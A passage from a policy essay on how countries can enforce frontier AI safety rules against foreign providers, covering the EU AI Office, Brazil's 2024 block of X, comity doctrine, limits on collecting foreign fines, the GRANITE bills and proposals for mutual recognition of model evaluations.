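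Enforcement takes staff. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that, before the powers took effect, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people and that the AI Office had struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Access was voluntary at the time. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the nonprofit Pour Demain for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

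Forty people can read many safety reports, but they probably can't run their own deep evaluations of several frontier models at once, when each may change every few months. The AI Office can get help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the European Commission called to a special meeting in October to discuss loss of control. The Office can also hire others, but the July rules require it to consider any contracts they had with the provider over the previous 12 months. This is a sound precaution, although it may rule out some of the people who know these models best.

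Insiders may be the easiest source of evidence about failures that outsiders can't see. Mätzler mentions that the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other providers' models. An engineer in California who knows that her employer skipped a test could quickly report it to the Office, but whether she would keep her job depends mostly on American law.

### Local representatives

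All of this assumes that the company answers its mail. Many laws therefore require a foreign company to appoint somebody local to receive it.

Article 54 of the AI Act requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before placing a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If it believes the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why, which alerts the regulator to a problem it might otherwise have missed.

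Fines under Article 101 of the AI Act fall on the provider, and a professional representative has no model weights to inspect and little money to seize. Article 27 of the GDPR, a similar rule, has the same weakness. In 2021 the High Court in London held that people could not sue a company's GDPR representative for the company's own breaches. That year the Dutch privacy authority also fined Locatefamily.com, a site that published people's addresses, €525,000 for having no representative in the EU, but the company had nobody there from whom the authority could collect the fine.

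In South Korea, the maximum fine for failing to appoint a representative is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. A fine that small would hardly influence a frontier provider, which would appoint a representative because it wants to do business in the country.

A government can put pressure on a foreign provider by threatening to imprison its local representative. In September 2021 Russia threatened to prosecute Google's employees in the country, and Google and Apple removed an opposition voting app from their stores. Critics call rules that require local staff "hostage-taking laws". A democracy can limit the danger by making the representative liable only for failing to pass on documents, but the representative is then less useful against a company that refuses to cooperate.

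### Brazil's block of X

Brazil's 2024 dispute with the social network X showed what a country can do when a company removes its local staff. Alexandre de Moraes, a judge on Brazil's Supreme Federal Court, had ordered X to block accounts under investigation for spreading disinformation and attacking democratic institutions. In April, X's owner, Elon Musk, said the company would defy the orders, and its unpaid fines grew over the following months. On 17 August X closed its Brazilian office, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its representative, but it kept serving its roughly 20 million Brazilian users from abroad.

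On 28 August Moraes gave X 24 hours to appoint a new representative. It did not, and on 30 August he ordered network operators to block the site. He also told Apple and Google to remove X and several VPN apps from their stores, then withdrew that part of the order the same day. Anyone who used a VPN to reach X still risked a fine of 50,000 reais a day, about $9,000. A panel of five judges, including Moraes, upheld the block on 2 September.

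Moraes had also frozen the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX, on the theory that it and X belonged to one economic group. Starlink at first refused to block X for its own customers, then complied. On 13 September Moraes had 18.35 million reais ($3.3 million) moved from X's and Starlink's accounts to the treasury, about 11 million of it from Starlink.

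Five days later X reappeared on many Brazilian phones. It had started routing its traffic through Cloudflare, and operators could not block the Cloudflare addresses it used without also blocking many other sites. X called the change inadvertent. Moraes set a new fine of 5 million reais a day, and Cloudflare helped the telecoms regulator separate X's traffic from the rest. On 20 September X named a representative. It also blocked the disputed accounts. The payments totalled about 28.6 million reais ($5.2 million). Moraes lifted the block on 8 October, 39 days after ordering it.

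Losing the Brazilian market seems to have made X comply after months of fines had failed, because X wanted its users and advertisers there back. In February 2025 Moraes blocked the video site Rumble for also failing to name a representative, but Rumble had much less to lose in Brazil and refused to comply.

Taking Starlink's money is harder to defend, because Starlink and X had different shareholders and Starlink had not disobeyed the orders about X's accounts. A regulator that collects from any company with the same controlling owner will get paid more often, but it will also give investors a reason to stay away.

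The case is also an incomplete guide for AI safety. Moraes could see from Brasília whether X had blocked an account. If Brazil blocked a model until the provider handed over its test results, somebody would still have to judge whether the provider had reported them fully and honestly. Patients could also still reach the model through the French developer's app, which connects through the developer's own server. Brazil would have to block that app too, and every other foreign app built on the same model.

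### Companies in between

A foreign provider usually depends on other companies to reach its customers, and a regulator may find those companies easier to reach.

App stores are the quickest to act, because Apple and Google have staff and revenue almost everywhere and can remove an app in one country within hours. Removal stops most new phone users from installing a chatbot, but it does not affect the website, as Italy found with DeepSeek, or developers who use the API.

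Payment firms can cut off a provider's income from a country. In 2006, the US Congress did this to foreign gambling sites by making banks and card companies set up procedures to block payments to illegal ones. This approach is suited to dealing with a provider that sells subscriptions to Brazilians who pay with Brazilian cards, but it would do nothing about a free chatbot, and very little if the paying customer is a developer in France.

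Cloud companies are the only intermediaries that can also supply evidence. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies keep records of large customers, verify some of what those customers report, and cut off those that break the rules. They already have billing information and basic data about how their hardware is used, from which they could probably tell whether a customer is training or serving a model and how many operations the work took. The AI Office could use these records to check whether a provider had told it about every model above the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold.

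The same records would not show which data a provider trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues explain that a cloud company can't currently verify either without access to its customer's code and data. Cloud companies could therefore carry out the checks on computing power requested in the open letter, but not the checks on test results.

Some leading labs also run their own data centres or are closely tied to the company that does, so the company inspecting a lab may not be independent of it. And most of the relevant machines are outside Brazil and the EU. Brazil could order a cloud company to stop serving a model from its São Paulo data centre, but if it ordered the same company to shut down the provider's servers in Virginia, it would be making a worldwide order through a third party. Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme needs many countries to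 join, since AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight.

Articles 91 to 93 give the AI Office powers over the provider only, so the EU would need another legal basis to involve an intermediary such as an app store or a bank.

### A lab with European revenue and a company with none

The table ranks the measures by how much pressure each puts on a provider that refuses to cooperate. The first column covers a frontier lab with staff and paying customers in Europe, and the second covers a company with neither.

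| Lever | Lab with European revenue and staff | Company with neither |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the market, by order or network block | Very strong, since it costs revenue every day | Weak, and users can get around a block |
| Fines | Strong, because there are assets to seize | Hard to collect |
| Payment firms | Strong, but seldom necessary | Little to cut off |
| Cloud companies | Useful mainly for records | Strong if it rents servers from a firm the EU can reach |
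| App stores | Moderate, since business customers use the API | Often the fastest way to limit a free chatbot |
| Local representative | Good for getting answers | Useless if it won't appoint one |

The two companies differ most clearly in whether they can be forced to pay fines. Courts in every member state can enforce a Commission fine by seizing a lab's bank balances or the payments its European customers owe it. American courts generally do not enforce other countries' fines, so an American company with no assets in Europe can ignore a European fine, as Clearview apparently has.

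A large lab would probably never let a dispute get that far. If it earns €5 billion a year in the EU, withdrawing would cost it about €14 million in revenue a day. Within three months, it would lose more than the maximum fine on a turnover of €40 billion. The lab's real choice is between answering and leaving. In dealing with such a company, the AI Office is weakest at telling a good answer from a bad one.

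How much the AI Office can learn about the second company's model depends largely on whether the weights are public. If they are, the office can download the model and test it without asking permission or having its questions logged. It would learn what the model can do, but not how the company trained it or what the company is working on next. If the weights are private, the office can test the model only through the company's public service, and only until the company blocks its accounts. To learn anything about the company's security or unreleased models, the office would need an insider or help from the company's home government.

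## When the demands of two countries conflict

A home government will not always help a foreign regulator. It may protect the provider from foreign fines, or even forbid it to hand over what the regulator wants. Countries' demands can clash in three ways:

- The rules differ, but the provider can obey them all. If one country wants an incident report within 24 hours and another within 72, a report after 20 hours satisfies both.
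- Obeying one rule means breaking another. If France demands a document that American law forbids the provider to send abroad, the provider has to disobey somebody.
- The home country shields the provider. No American law stops the provider from paying a Brazilian fine, but American courts won't make it pay.

### Hartford Fire and true conflicts

American lawyers call it a "true conflict" when a company cannot obey both countries' rules. In the leading case, *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), the London reinsurers argued that American courts should decline to hear the claims out of comity, because Britain regulated the London insurance market and allowed what they had done. The British government supported them. The Supreme Court rejected the argument by five votes to four. British law had not required the reinsurers to act together, so they could have obeyed both countries'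 laws by acting separately.

Justice Scalia, writing for the four dissenting justices on this point, thought that two laws conflict whenever they lead to different results. He has a point, because the majority's test gives weight to a country's orders to its companies but little weight to its deliberate decision to leave them free.

Under that test, safety rules for frontier models should seldom produce a true conflict, because governments rarely forbid a provider from testing its model or securing the weights. Conflicts are more likely over access to models and records. The EU's AI Office can fine a provider for refusing access, while an order like the June 2026 directive would require an American licence before the office's foreign evaluators could use the model. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without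 official approval. If the AI Office counts as such a body, a Chinese provider could face conflicting demands whenever the office asks for documents. In both cases the home government can remove the conflict by giving permission, so a regulator can fairly expect the provider to have asked for it.

OpenAI has faced a milder version of this problem. In May 2025 a judge in New York ordered it to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case. The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased, with an exception for legal claims, but lawyers could argue about whether that covers a lawsuit in America. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended in September 2025.

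### How comity balancing works

Some courts go beyond the narrow test and weigh the two countries' interests. The best-known list of factors comes from *Timberlane*, a 1976 decision of the Ninth Circuit about the Honduran timber trade. It considers:

- how far the two countries' laws or policies conflict
- the nationality of the companies and where they are based
- which country could actually secure compliance
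- how the effects in the United States compare with the effects elsewhere
- whether the defendant meant to harm American commerce, and whether the harm was foreseeable
- how important the conduct in the United States was compared with the conduct abroad

No factor has a fixed weight. Suppose a Brazilian judge used the list to decide whether to apply Brazil's testing rules to a Californian provider. The injured patients are in Brazil, which favours applying the rules, but the engineers are in California, which weighs against it. The judge could not tell from the list how many injuries would outweigh the engineers' location.

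The dispute over Chinese vitamin C shows how hard the result is to predict. In 2005 American buyers sued Chinese manufacturers for fixing prices, and the manufacturers replied that Chinese law had required them to. The buyers won about $147 million at trial. An appeals court threw out the award in 2016, but the Supreme Court sent the case back in 2018 because the appeals court had deferred too much to the Chinese government's account of its own law. In 2021 the appeals court threw out the award again, by two votes to one, because it found a true conflict and decided that comity required dismissal. The case took 16 years, so a provider that wants to launch a model next month can't plan around the test the court applied.

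Critics also doubt that judges weigh the two countries' interests impartially. In 1984 the federal appeals court in Washington reviewed the earlier cases and observed that "the domestic forum is rarely unseated". Twenty years later, the Supreme Court rejected case-by-case balancing in another price-fixing dispute as "too complex to prove workable". A legislature can avoid much of the uncertainty by writing the restraint into the statute, for example by excusing a provider that shows its home country's law forbids compliance.

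### Yahoo's suit in California

In December 2000, Yahoo sued the two French organisations in California, seeking a declaration that American courts would not enforce the French orders about Nazi memorabilia. Shortly afterwards it banned most Nazi items from its auctions worldwide, but said the French case was not the reason.

In November 2001 a federal judge in San Jose ruled for Yahoo. He accepted that France could decide what was lawful in France, but held that an American court could not enforce the French orders without breaching the First Amendment.

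The Ninth Circuit reversed this decision in January 2006 by six votes to five, but the six judges disagreed on the reason. Three thought the court had no power over the French organisations. The other three thought the dispute was not ready for a decision, because the organisations had not tried to collect the daily penalty, Yahoo had already changed its policy, and it was unclear whether France would require anything more that would affect Americans. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that May.

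As a result, no American appeals court decided whether the First Amendment protected Yahoo from the French orders. The three judges who considered the case premature thought an American court was very unlikely to enforce the penalty anyway, because it was a fine.

### Foreign fines and the SPEECH Act

The US Supreme Court said in 1825 that one country's courts do not enforce another country's penal laws, and English courts have a similar rule. In 1892 the Supreme Court explained that a law is penal if its purpose is to punish a wrong against the state rather than to compensate an injured person. A fine that goes to Brazil's treasury is penal under this test, whatever it is for.

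The rule protects a provider from fines for breaking safety duties as well as fines over speech, but not from compensation claims. If the Brazilian patient sued over the overdose and won damages in Brazil, she could ask a Californian court to enforce the judgment. The court would check that the proceedings were fair and that the provider had enough connection with Brazil. If a receiving country lets injured people sue, they may therefore be able to collect money in California that its regulator cannot.

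Defamation is an exception. English courts used to attract claims from around the world, including one by a Saudi businessman against Rachel Ehrenfeld, an American author whose book had sold 23 copies in England. Congress responded with the SPEECH Act, in force since August 2010. Under the Act, an American court may not enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as much as American law does, or the defendant would have lost under American law too. The court must also find that the foreign court's jurisdiction met American standards of due process.

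If a model falsely accused a Brazilian of murder, the SPEECH Act could protect the provider's American assets from the resulting defamation judgment. The Act covers only defamation, so it would not protect those assets from a judgment over dangerous medical advice.

### 4chan v Ofcom

The American forum 4chan has tested how far a company can use American courts against a foreign safety regulator. In 2025 Ofcom, acting under Britain's Online Safety Act, demanded 4chan's assessment of illegal content and its worldwide revenue. 4chan did not answer, and Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus daily penalties that reached a total of £6,000. In March 2026 Ofcom fined it another £520,000, mostly for failing to check users' ages.

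The forums 4chan and Kiwi Farms sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025. Ofcom claimed the immunity that foreign governments normally have in American courts. The forums invoked an exception for commercial activity, arguing that only private companies can lawfully moderate content in the United States, according to Mondaq's *dear ofcom your case is legally void*. On 15 September 2026 Judge Rudolph Contreras rejected this argument and dismissed the case because Ofcom was acting as a regulator. In his view, the forums were using American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield" (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*).

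Contreras said that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and need not enforce penal ones, but he did not decide whether the British demands breached the First Amendment. Byrne (2026), who is 4chan's lawyer, quotes the passages on enforcement in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, a title that overstates what Ofcom conceded. Ofcom's chief executive told a parliamentary committee in October that if foreign courts get in the way, at some point "we won’t be able to recover that money", but that statement does not give up Ofcom's claim to a right to regulate.

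Even so, by October companies had paid only two of the eleven fines Ofcom had issued under the Act since March 2025. According to a report quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026), four of the sites that had not paid had blocked British users and three had changed nothing. For Ofcom, the blocks are a partial success, since the law is meant to protect people in Britain.

A frontier AI provider could not easily defy the British regulator the way 4chan has. 4chan has no staff or operations in Britain, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have customers and offices there.

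### The GRANITE bills

Byrne also drafted the first version of the GRANITE Act, a proposed shield against foreign censorship laws. Wyoming's legislature was the first to consider it, in a version that would have let people sue a foreign state for $1 million per violation or 10% of the defendant's American revenue. The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming GRANITE Act* (2026) records that the House passed the bill by 46 votes to 12 in February 2026 and that the Senate did not take it up on 3 March. LegiScan's *Wyoming Legislature* (2026) shows that the session has since ended, so the bill can no longer pass.

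Representative Michael Rulli introduced a federal version in the House in late August, according to Reason's *Foreign regulators are trying to censor Americans online* (2026). The bill would forbid American courts to recognise or enforce any judgment, fine, order or demand under a foreign censorship law. It would also remove the immunity that protected Ofcom, but a company could win only a declaration that the foreign demand is unenforceable. By October the Senate had a matching bill, and another House bill, the HOMEFRONT Act, had a similar aim. All three will lapse on 3 January 2027 if this Congress does not pass them.

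The federal bill would change less than its supporters suggest, because American courts already refuse to collect most foreign fines. Alexandersson (2026), in *GRANITE ACT*, describes the bill as a bar on enforcement in America, not a ban on foreign regulation. He points out that the EU could still act against the large platforms' European subsidiaries, which are often in Ireland.

### Washington's measures against foreign regulators

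The US government has also put pressure on foreign regulators directly:

- In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign fines and rules that he considered unfair to American technology companies. It has no end date.
- In May 2025 the State Department announced visa restrictions for foreign officials who censor speech that American law protects. That December it barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and four people from groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation.
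- In July 2025 the Treasury imposed financial sanctions on Alexandre de Moraes, the Brazilian judge who had blocked X. It lifted them in December 2025.
- In August 2025 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned more than a dozen technology companies that they might break American law if they censored Americans, or weakened their privacy and security, to satisfy a foreign government. The letter was a warning and did not accuse any company of a breach.

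The sanctions on Moraes show that a regulator may face personal consequences, but they did not make Brazil withdraw its orders against X, which had already complied. The FTC letter may matter more to providers because it could create true conflicts where none existed. If Brazil ordered a provider to withhold an answer worldwide and the FTC treated withholding it from Americans as unlawful, the provider could not obey both. An order to filter the answer only in Brazil, or to protect the weights better, would avoid this conflict.

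### Free speech and safety duties

Most of these American measures concern censorship. An order about a model's answers looks much like a content order, but a duty to test the model, secure its weights or report a theft looks less like one.

The provider's best argument is against reporting duties. The First Amendment protects companies from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced, and the Ninth Circuit relied on this in two 2024 cases about California laws. One law made social networks report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The other made companies assess and report whether their services exposed children to harmful material. The court found that both duties probably violated the First Amendment because they forced companies to give opinions on contested subjects, even though the reports about children would go only to the state. A provider could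 similarly object that it has no settled way to measure whether a risk is "acceptable", and that a safety framework forces it to take a position.

The reply to a compelled-speech objection is that many safety reports contain facts. Carmakers report defects to regulators, and drug companies report side effects. Since 1985 the US Supreme Court has allowed governments to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures in advertising, provided they are not too burdensome. An AI provider can likewise report a test score, or that somebody copied a model's weights, without giving an opinion. Regulators who want their requirements to survive a court challenge should therefore ask what the provider did and found, and be more careful about asking for its views on risks to society.

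Security duties hardly involve speech. A duty to test before release is a slightly harder case, because a provider could argue that the model's answers are speech and object to the delay. In a 2025 Florida case over a teenager's suicide, the chatbot company Character Technologies argued that its output was speech. The judge let the company rely on its users' right to receive information, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, as Huq (2026) explains in *When AI Speaks, Can Its Developer Claim Freedom of Expression?*. Even if higher courts decide that it is speech, a rule requiring a test for biological weapons does not favour one opinion over another. A rule that forbids release unless the model refuses certain topics is easier to challenge.

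The federal GRANITE bill might still cover some reporting duties. According to the R Street Institute's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (2026), the bill's definition of censorship includes compelled disclosures that would chill expression and would conflict with the First Amendment if an American government required them. A provider that invoked this definition against the EU would have to argue that the similar duties in California's SB 53 are also unconstitutional.

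The First Amendment also has no force in a receiving country's courts. On 30 October 2026 the High Court in London dismissed challenges by Meta, X and TikTok to Ofcom's demands for information. Inforrm's *Law and Media Round Up* (2026) calls these the first cases to test those powers. The companies had argued, among other things, that Ofcom did not need the information and that its demands were disproportionate.

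### When one country's rule spreads

Providers can usually comply with different countries' safety rules, so their main choice is whether to offer one version of a model everywhere or separate versions for different countries. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for what happens when companies apply the EU's rules worldwide for their own commercial reasons.

A provider weighs the sales it would lose outside the EU by offering the strict version everywhere against the cost of building and maintaining two versions. Suppose it would lose $20 million a year outside the EU. If a filter for European requests costs $1 million a year, the provider will make a regional version. If the rule concerns the training data, a separate version might require a second training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and the provider will use the strict version everywhere.

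In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) used this reasoning to forecast the AI Act's effects while it was still a proposal. They called the expensive case "early forking", where a company must change something fundamental early in development and then maintain two products. They listed four other conditions that favour worldwide adoption: a large market that multinational companies serve, stricter rules than elsewhere, a capable regulator, and customers who keep buying when a product becomes more expensive or slightly worse.

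Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to adopt some EU rules worldwide, particularly large American companies selling "high-risk" systems such as medical devices and software for managing workers. They thought this was most likely for requirements on risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity, and less likely for regional products such as credit scoring. They thought the same might happen with foundation models, their term for general-purpose models, because developers would want products built on their models to meet EU requirements by default. They also expected other countries to copy parts of the EU law.

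Their main prediction is still largely untested because the EU has postponed most of the high-risk rules. One of the postponed rules, which requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights, will not apply until December 2027, according to Uuk.

The evidence on frontier models broadly supports the forecast for testing and security. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the EU's whole Code of Practice, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The signatories have little reason to test a model less carefully for other markets than for Europe. But EU law is not the only cause. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, almost a year before the AI Act became law, and California now requires similar documents.

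Providers have mostly made regional versions of outputs and product features, as the forecast's reasoning implies. For example, OpenAI added an age check for Italy, and xAI promised country-specific image blocks. Companies have seldom kept a model out of Europe altogether. Other countries have copied the EU selectively, as South Korea did when it tied safety duties to training computation.

The R Street Institute objects that the Brussels effect lets European regulators shape what Americans may say and see, since platforms tend to keep one set of terms worldwide. This objection is serious against content rules but much weaker against tests for dangerous abilities, because those tests at most delay Americans' access to a model.

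### Accepting each other's tests

Even compatible rules can be wasteful. If 20 countries each wanted two weeks of exclusive access to evaluate a new model, the evaluations would take 40 weeks, and the provider might have replaced the model by then. Mutual recognition would let the countries keep their own laws but accept one another's evaluations.

Chemical regulation is a good precedent. Since 1981, members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) have accepted safety data from laboratories in other member countries that followed agreed methods. Each government still decides whether to allow the chemical. This is safer than accepting another country's decision, which is roughly what went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX. Brazil could likewise use British data on whether a model helps with biological weapons and still refuse to allow it.

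Countries don't yet agree on how to test models, and small differences in prompts, tools or time allowed can change a model's score. The tested model must also be the one that Brazilians use. A provider could prove that the weights are identical by publishing a digital fingerprint of the file, but the fingerprint would not cover filters and instructions, which may differ by country. The countries could therefore share tests of what the weights can do, while each runs its own short test of the local service.

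### A lead regulator

Another option is to let one regulator act for the rest, as under the GDPR's one-stop shop. The provider would not have to answer the same questions in every country, but the other regulators would depend on the lead regulator's diligence. Ireland's regulator leads for many American companies, and critics have long accused it of being slow and lenient.

Under the GDPR, other countries' data protection authorities can object to the lead authority's draft decision, and the European Data Protection Board can settle the dispute with a binding ruling. The Irish authority proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of Europeans' data to the United States, but in 2023 the board ordered it to impose one, and it fined Meta €1.2 billion.

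Outside the EU, the obvious lead regulator for most frontier models would be that of the United States. But Brazil and the United States have no common AI law, and no board that could overrule a US regulator. Without such a check, having a lead regulator would amount to home-country control. A more modest arrangement from banking might suit AI better. The home supervisor of an international bank chairs a "college" where it shares information with supervisors from other countries. Those supervisors keep their own powers over what the bank does locally.

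### The Finnish and Norwegian initiative

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. It asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluators with enough access, and it asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

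Leaders from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, initially signed the call for global oversight of AI, as did the president of the European Commission. By 25 September, 26 countries had signed, but the United States and China had not, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reports that Washington was rejecting any push to regulate AI at the same UN meeting.

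A second declaration followed in Paris on 9 November. Governments and companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige 2026, *Finland’s AI Safety Push*). Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere joined (Nichols 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). Canada is also proposing a Technology Stability Board for AI. On 3 December its AI minister said that countries needed to set up a global safety board very quickly (Karadeglija 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

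None of this has yet created an institution or a binding duty. The absence of the two main home countries matters a great deal, because an international body would learn that an unreleased Californian model had crossed a threshold only if the provider or the US government told it. The EU hopes that the Democrats' victory in the November midterms will make an agreement easier. Uuk reports that the Commission's president sees an opportunity to work with Congress but expects it to take time.

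The signatories could start without the United States by agreeing on one set of tests and making them a condition of sale in all their markets. A provider that wants customers in Germany, Canada and Singapore would then have a commercial reason to give the new body's evaluators access to its model. US law would not normally stop it from doing so, but the US government might retaliate with tariffs or with an export control that bars foreign evaluators from accessing the model.
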